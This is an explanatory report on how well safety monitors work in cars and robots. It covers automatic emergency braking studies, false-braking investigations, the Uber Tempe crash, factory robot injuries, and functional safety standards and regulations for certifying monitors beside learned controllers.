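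This method assumes that automatic braking doesn't make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose abrupt braking increases those crashes from 100 to 105, while the system cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead from 100 to 52. The true reduction would be 48%, but the method would give 50.5%. Any such error is probably small. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership's work, reports that a study using the mileage of individual vehicles found a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% for crash-based methods.

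Other confounders are harder to remove. Newer cars have fewer crashes even without the system, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of this trend for model years from 2020 onwards, when few cars lacked the system. They knew which cars were built with the system, but not whether drivers had switched it off or how they drove. Every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so the study can't show how many crashes the monitor prevented by braking and how many the driver prevented after a warning. None of this is likely to account for a reduction of almost half.

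### Pedestrians and darkness

The benefit for pedestrians is much less certain. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from IIHS, an institute funded by US car insurers, reports a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes for cars with pedestrian braking, far above the 8.5% that PARTS found. PARTS, the larger study, also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, and its correction for newer cars may have lowered its figure, but neither difference clearly explains the gap.

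The benefit is plausibly smaller in pedestrian crashes than in rear-end crashes, because a pedestrian may give much less warning. Someone who steps off the kerb 1.5 m from a car's path and walks at 1.6 m/s reaches it in 0.94 s. The car from the worked case needs 1.24 s to avoid them by stopping. If it commands full braking as soon as they move, it still hits them at about 8 m/s.

According to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), automatic emergency braking reduced the risk of a pedestrian crash by 32% to 33% in daylight or under streetlights, but over a third of pedestrian deaths occur in unlit darkness. IIHS found no difference in pedestrian crash risk between cars with and without the system at night on roads without streetlights. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* also found no evidence of a benefit at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h)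 or more, or when the car was turning.

In the motoring association AAA's night tests with a pedestrian dummy, the systems' success rate rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025, as ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports. High-visibility clothing helped some systems but stopped others from detecting the dummy at all. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) adds that results varied widely between models. The crash data don't yet show whether real pedestrians are safer at night. PARTS found no difference between light and darkness for pedestrian braking, but had too few crashes to rule one out.

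### The US rule

In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily pledged to put automatic braking on at least 95% of the cars, pickups and vans they sold in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have done so. A system could qualify by slowing a car by only 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so the car would still crash at 15 mph (24 km/h).

A federal rule from May 2024 is much stricter. NHTSA amended it that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The rule requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and automatic braking for both vehicles and pedestrians. Cars must avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The system must also activate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians,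 according to Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. With the braking assumed earlier, a car traveling at 62 mph must brake about 2 s before impact to avoid a stationary car, when the driver could still steer around it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, challenged the rule in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how a government freeze then made it even less certain when the rule would take effect and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, so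 the 2029 deadline still stands.

The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The test results support the regulator's view that current systems don't meet the standard. But they also show that drivers and pedestrians lack protection in the conditions where the rule would help most. A later deadline gives manufacturers less reason to hurry. The regulator also asked for data on false alarms, which could show whether the stricter requirements would make cars brake unnecessarily.

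### Braking for no reason

A monitor that rarely misses a hazard can still raise more false alarms than real ones, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose someone drives 500 hours a year and the monitor checks the road ten times a second, which makes 18 million checks a year. If only one in 18 million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car brakes for no reason about once a year, perhaps more often than the driver faces a real emergency.

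In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars that braked unexpectedly. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 vehicles. Drivers described sudden braking at higher speeds with nothing ahead in their lane. The investigation later grew to cover 695,000 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports.

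Tesla released software updates in early 2022. Reports of unexpected braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers. It found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

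Complaints about Honda cars were more serious. NHTSA (2024) upgraded an investigation of CR-V and Accord models after counting 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to unwanted braking. Of the 1,294 complaints the agency had received directly, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA reports that Honda suggested some customers had misunderstood the system's limits, and that many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. NHTSA opened a further stage of investigation into 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

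These numbers don't give a false alarm rate, because many drivers never complain, some complaints may concern justified braking, and the files don't relate the events to the distance driven. The crash studies are somewhat reassuring, because a system whose braking often caused crashes would not halve rear-end crashes in the mileage-based comparison. But that comparison counts only crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, so it could miss an increase in cars being hit from behind.

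### The Uber accident in Tempe

Designers can reduce false alarms by making a monitor wait for more evidence, but the delay can be fatal. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

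| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that she is in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
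| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 63 km/h |

Uber's developers had added the delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. If, after the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car only gradually. Like the formal version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the design did not require maximum braking just to reduce the impact.

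At 1.2 s before impact, the car was roughly 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at about 19 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from then on would have cut the impact speed to about 7 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. The delay made the impact much worse, but the software had already wasted more than four seconds. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would keep crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A monitor using a reachable set would not have needed the right label, because it could have allowed for an unidentified object moving into the lane.

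The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had it turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Although the manufacturer ran these simulations itself, they are strong evidence for leaving an independent monitor on.

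The operator was the only remaining protection, and she had been watching a television programme on her phone. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay and left Volvo's braking system on during automated driving.

### Robots in factories

Accident records for factory robots are much sparser. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance on the robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) reports 77 accidents, drawn from US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head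 and torso.

Maintenance matters because it brings workers into areas that fences normally keep them out of. In June 2016, Regina Elsea went into a robot station at a car parts factory in Alabama to clear a fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. The US Department of Labor cited the company, Ajin USA, for failing to use procedures that stop machines from starting up during such work. A monitor that predicts collisions can't help in such a case if it is off or its sensors don't cover the inside of the station.

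The totals in these two studies don't show how many accidents happened after someone bypassed a safeguard. They separate stationary from mobile robots but don't show whether an arm was collaborative or what kind of monitor it had. Severe-injury reports cover hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye, so they leave out most of the bruises that a collaborative arm might cause. They also leave out cases in which a monitor stopped an arm in time to prevent an accident.

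The studies also do not compare injuries with hours worked near robots. Even a company that kept such records would need a great many robots to detect whether a monitor reduces severe injuries. Suppose arms without a predictive monitor cause one severe injury per 10,000 arm-years, and the monitor halves that rate. If 1,000 arms of each kind run for five years, the most likely result is no severe injuries in either group. Researchers would need about half a million arm-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

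There is therefore no field evidence on whether predictive monitors reduce injuries from robot arms. The laboratory tests of SARA shield can't show how many injuries it would prevent over years of use. Field evidence is also missing for the barrier filters, learned monitors and humanoid stopping systems described earlier. Factories could collect records of a monitor's interventions much sooner than injury statistics, but someone would still have to work out which interventions had prevented harm and which were false alarms.

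## What must be proved before a monitor may protect people?

Nobody has injury statistics for predictive monitors on robot arms, so a manufacturer has to justify such a monitor by analysis before anyone works beside it. This analysis falls under functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. A monitor that stops the arm protects people only if its sensors, computer and brakes all work, whereas a fence around the arm protects them whatever the control system does.

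### From a hazard to a performance level

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm. Risk combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. A safety function is something the control system does to reduce a particular risk, for example stopping the arm when someone comes too close. Engineers first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by choosing a weaker arm, and use safety functions for the risk that remains.

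DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how the standard ISO 13849-1 determines how reliable a safety function must be. The engineer asks whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are in the danger area often or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. If a robot arm could permanently injure someone who works beside it all day, its stop function needs performance level d when that person can usually dodge the arm, and level e when they can't.

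Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the hourly probability of a dangerous failure. The 2023 edition of the standard shortens the name to PFH. IEC 61508 and related standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous operation per failure | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 | 1 |
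| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | 3 |

At the upper limit of level d, a thousand arms running day and night would have almost nine dangerous failures a year. Such a failure disables the safety function, but it injures someone only if they need protection before anybody discovers the fault.

The designer also has to write down exactly what the function does. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the specification includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart. It must also state which function takes priority if two conflict. For the cart with the hot drink, the designer would have to specify that avoiding a person takes priority over avoiding a spill.

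### Why a low failure rate is not enough

ISO 13849-1 also sorts control systems into categories by their structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, meaning one chain from sensor to brake. Category 2 adds regular tests of that channel. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels. Category 4 must also withstand faults that build up undetected.

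Suppose one channel fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, within the range for level b. If the arm has two such channels, either of which can stop it, and engineers inspect and repair both once a year, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 1 in 900. That is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the range for level d.

This calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If 5% of faults disable both channels at once, for instance because the channels share a power supply, these faults add 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and more than double the total. Categories 2 to 4 therefore require measures against common causes of failure.

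A single channel can reach a similar figure if it tests itself. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures these tests can detect. With 90% coverage and an immediate stop after each detected fault, the single channel's rate falls to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But one fault that the tests miss still leaves the arm unprotected, whereas a two-channel arm would have its other channel. The category reflects this difference, which an average failure rate does not show.

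Design mistakes are harder to express as a rate, because every copy of the software contains them. Two computers running the same neural network will both fail to detect the same person. The standard calls these systematic failures and relies on planning, reviews and tests throughout development to prevent them. DGUV reports that the standard's chapter on software has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Complex components also can't count as "well-tried", a status that Category 1 designs require.

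Engineers usually add up the failure rates of all the parts in a safety function. The camera-based prediction described in an earlier section has a PFH_D limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. If it counts as one part, the computer, wiring and brakes can add only 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ before the total exceeds the maximum for level d. The prediction also has a single channel, which rules out Category 3, as Thumm and colleagues acknowledge.

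### What changed for robots in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general, which is one reason that combination became the usual target for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition has largely abandoned this blanket rule. An annex now gives a default level for almost every safety function, including level c for an emergency stop and level d for reduced speed and for a protective stop, the kind that a monitor triggers. A designer who chooses a different level must support it with a more thorough risk assessment. The edition also creates a class of very weak robots, for which level b is usually enough.

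According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the first part of the standard also requires manufacturers to provide more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few.

The draft of the new edition offered alternatives to two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists, lists one alternative as SIL 2 with a PFH_D below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. The specialists wondered whether single-channel safety systems would follow. The camera-based prediction would exceed this PFH_D limit by a factor of two. The version calibrated for a whole movement at once would easily meet the limit, but its regions would be much larger.

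### Certifying the monitor instead of the controller

A learned controller is hard to certify under this system because its behaviour comes from training data, leaving no complete specification to check it against. Hess and colleagues apply the reasoning behind the Simplex architecture to certification, and argue that most of the safety case can rest on a monitor instead. One proof about the monitor can then cover a class of situations that testers would otherwise have to try one by one.

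They express the risk from a hazard as a product of four factors:

risk = R_HB × P_E|HB × P_C|E × P_S|C

The table applies this to the cart, with invented numbers.

| Factor | Meaning for the cart | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_HB, rate of hazardous behaviour | The controller fails to brake where it should | 0.1 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| P_E\|HB, probability of a critical event | Someone is in the way | 0.1 | 0.1 |
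| P_C\|E, probability that nothing can control the event | The cart hits them | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| P_S\|C, probability of severe harm | The impact injures them badly | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk | Severe injuries | 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The monitor lowers the third factor without improving the controller. The cart would severely injure someone about once in 2,000 hours without the monitor, and about once in ten million hours with it. Limits on contact force lower the fourth factor.

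This also changes what the manufacturer has to test. To show by driving alone, at 95% confidence, that severe injuries happen less than once in ten million hours, the manufacturer would have to run the cart for about 30 million hours without a severe injury. A controller that misbehaves once in ten hours will misbehave about 30 times in 300 hours, enough to roughly estimate the first factor. After retraining the controller, the manufacturer can measure that factor again and keep the proof for the monitor.

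Hess and colleagues conclude that the third factor falls to zero in the ideal case, which requires exact measurements and complete knowledge of the failure set, the machine's states and the possible disturbances. They accept that no real system has these, so in practice a monitor can only reduce the factor.

### What still has to be validated

Suppose the proof for the cart's monitor is correct, but its sensors miss one in 1,000 people who are in the way. The cart then hits half of those people, as it would without a monitor, which adds 0.0005 to the third factor. Suppose also that the floor is more slippery than the design allows in 1% of critical events, and the cart hits someone in a tenth of these. That adds another 0.001. The third factor is then 0.0015 instead of 0.0001, so the risk is 15 times the figure in the table.

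Even one in 1,000 may be far too low, because it is an average over all encounters, while the third factor covers only moments when the controller is already doing something dangerous. If the controller and the monitor share a camera, the controller may be driving at someone because the camera has not detected them. If this explains one in five dangerous approaches, the monitor will miss the person in at least 20% of them and can make the cart at most five times safer. A separate sensor for the monitor would therefore improve safety more than a better proof.

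Validation also has to cover the conditions in which the machine will operate and the model of the machine, including the effects of worn brakes and heavy loads. The automotive standards that Hess and colleagues review require an automated vehicle to detect when it is approaching the limits of its operational design domain and then start a controlled fallback. People also have to identify the hazards, because the monitor can't do this itself. For example, an envelope can exclude a lamp cord dragging a pitcher off a table only after someone has recognised that this can happen.

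Some of these dangers involve no fault. A camera may work as designed and still not show a person in dark clothes. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough. The Cruise accident, in which investigators found no contributing fault, appears to fall under ISO 21448.

Hess and colleagues expect monitors to reduce testing, but acknowledge that nobody has measured by how much. Proving that an envelope is sound can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. Their argument is most convincing for a factory robot, whose controller may change every month while its brakes, floor and surroundings stay the same. Because household surroundings keep changing, much of the validation would have to cover them anyway.

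### Guidance on artificial intelligence in safety functions

The main general guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. According to Hess and colleagues, it recommends an arrangement much like the Simplex architecture, with a backup system and a monitor beside the learned component.

The monitoring in this arrangement is broader than checking an action boundary, because it is meant to detect when operating conditions no longer match the assumptions made during development, such as when a factory installs new lighting. A safety filter doesn't detect such a change unless the controller starts to propose unsafe actions. If the new lighting affects only the monitor's own camera, the filter may never detect it, so the camera needs a separate check.

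A technical report gives advice, so a manufacturer can't demonstrate safety just by following it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements. For road vehicles, Hess and colleagues read ISO/PAS 8800 as already requiring logic that supervises and limits the learned part, possibly with a backup that uses no artificial intelligence.

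### Rules in force and on the way

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in February 2025 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | The same, in the United States | Published |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots in the United States | Series complete since September 2026 |
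| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | In preparation |
| UN rules for automated driving | Vehicles that do all the driving | Adopted in June 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Six Chinese standards | Humanoid robots | In force from 1 April 2027 |

Standards are generally voluntary, but in the European Union they can have legal effect. If the European Commission lists a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026, along with the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, which gives the walking speeds used for separation distances. The same decision abolishes the list on 20 January 2027, when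 the Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive. Robot makers therefore have this presumption for four and a half months and will need a new listing under the Regulation to keep it. In January 2025, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for suitable standards (*Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025).

The Regulation addresses software more fully than the directive did. Its Annex I requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. Manufacturers may argue about whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before they sell it.

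A learned monitor could also fall under the EU's AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace safety organisation Eurogip, gives two examples, an autonomous anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, addresses the overlap between the AI Act and machinery rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until there are specific ones for machinery, but they must still assess risks according to current technical standards and the state of science. The AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*.

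Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the final part of the US standard R15.08 covers the duties of companies that use mobile robots. These duties matter for predictive monitors because a company that lets the floor become slippery or puts a shelf in front of a sensor can invalidate the assumptions behind the proof.

For automated cars, the UN rules described earlier require a safety case for the whole vehicle. A manufacturer can use a proof about its monitor as evidence, but must also justify the proof's assumptions about other drivers.

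### Robots that have to balance

Humanoid robots fit the existing standards poorly because they may fall when a safety function cuts their power. ISO 25785-1 is meant for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

China set standards earlier. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with a standards specialist who worked on the rules, describes the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots. They recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people. A robot must update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and calculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds.

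The speed limit makes a monitor's task easier but doesn't replace the monitor. Engineers reported a worst-case stopping time of 1.1 s for one humanoid. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels at most 0.55 m, while a person walking towards it covers almost 1.8 m. A 35 kg robot at 0.5 m/s carries about 4.4 J of kinetic energy, nine times the limit for a blunt contact with a hand, although only part of it would go into the hand. A fall would release far more energy, whatever the walking speed.

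Many of the other published figures measure how well a robot does its job. For example, it must grasp rigid objects successfully in at least 90% of attempts and extract information with at least 95% accuracy. These are reasonable minimum requirements for a new industry, but they can't be converted into dangerous failures per hour.

### Must a certifiable monitor be simple?

Many safety engineers would prefer a monitor with as few parts as possible because they have to validate each one. A light curtain can fail in a handful of ways, and an assessor can check them all. There is no comparable list of failures for a neural network, and ISO 13849-1 gives the assessor no specific requirements to check the network against. Hess and colleagues find that formally verified filters have succeeded mainly on machines with few variables in well-structured surroundings.

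One objection to such monitors is that they make robots useless near people. Thumm and colleagues call the certifiable methods highly conservative, and point out that a fixed safety zone treats every object inside it as a person. In their earlier comparison, an arm with a fixed zone completed 6.8% of its path while people worked at the same table. Frequent stops can also become a safety problem, because people have a strong motive to switch off a monitor that stops the arm whenever someone reaches for a screw. DGUV notes that ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

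But a simple monitor need not be crude. SARA shield has no learned parts, yet its arm completed 92.6% of the path in the same comparison. Most of the fixed zone's losses therefore came from a poor rule, which engineers can improve with geometry and physics they can verify. SARA shield still has to know where every hand is, so the dispute over robot arms is mostly about sensors.

A manufacturer could avoid part of this burden by using a certified laser scanner to detect whether anyone is near the arm. The arm runs at full speed when the area is empty. When someone is there, a verified limit keeps its energy low enough for contact to be harmless, and a learned camera system helps it avoid contact. Under that limit, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and a blunt gripper could still move at about 0.5 m/s. The camera would make the work smoother, but it wouldn't need a failure rate as low as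 one per million hours because nobody's safety would depend on it.

This solution doesn't work for a robot that carries knives or hot drinks, or for a heavy humanoid that could fall on someone. No simple limit makes contact harmless in these cases, and a monitor that recognises all the relevant hazards would need learned parts that nobody can yet certify to level d. Critics are right that simple monitors aren't enough for these robots, but that doesn't justify relying on an unproven one. Until the evidence improves, manufacturers can restrict how such a robot is used, for example by keeping it in an area that people enter only after it has stopped in a stable position.
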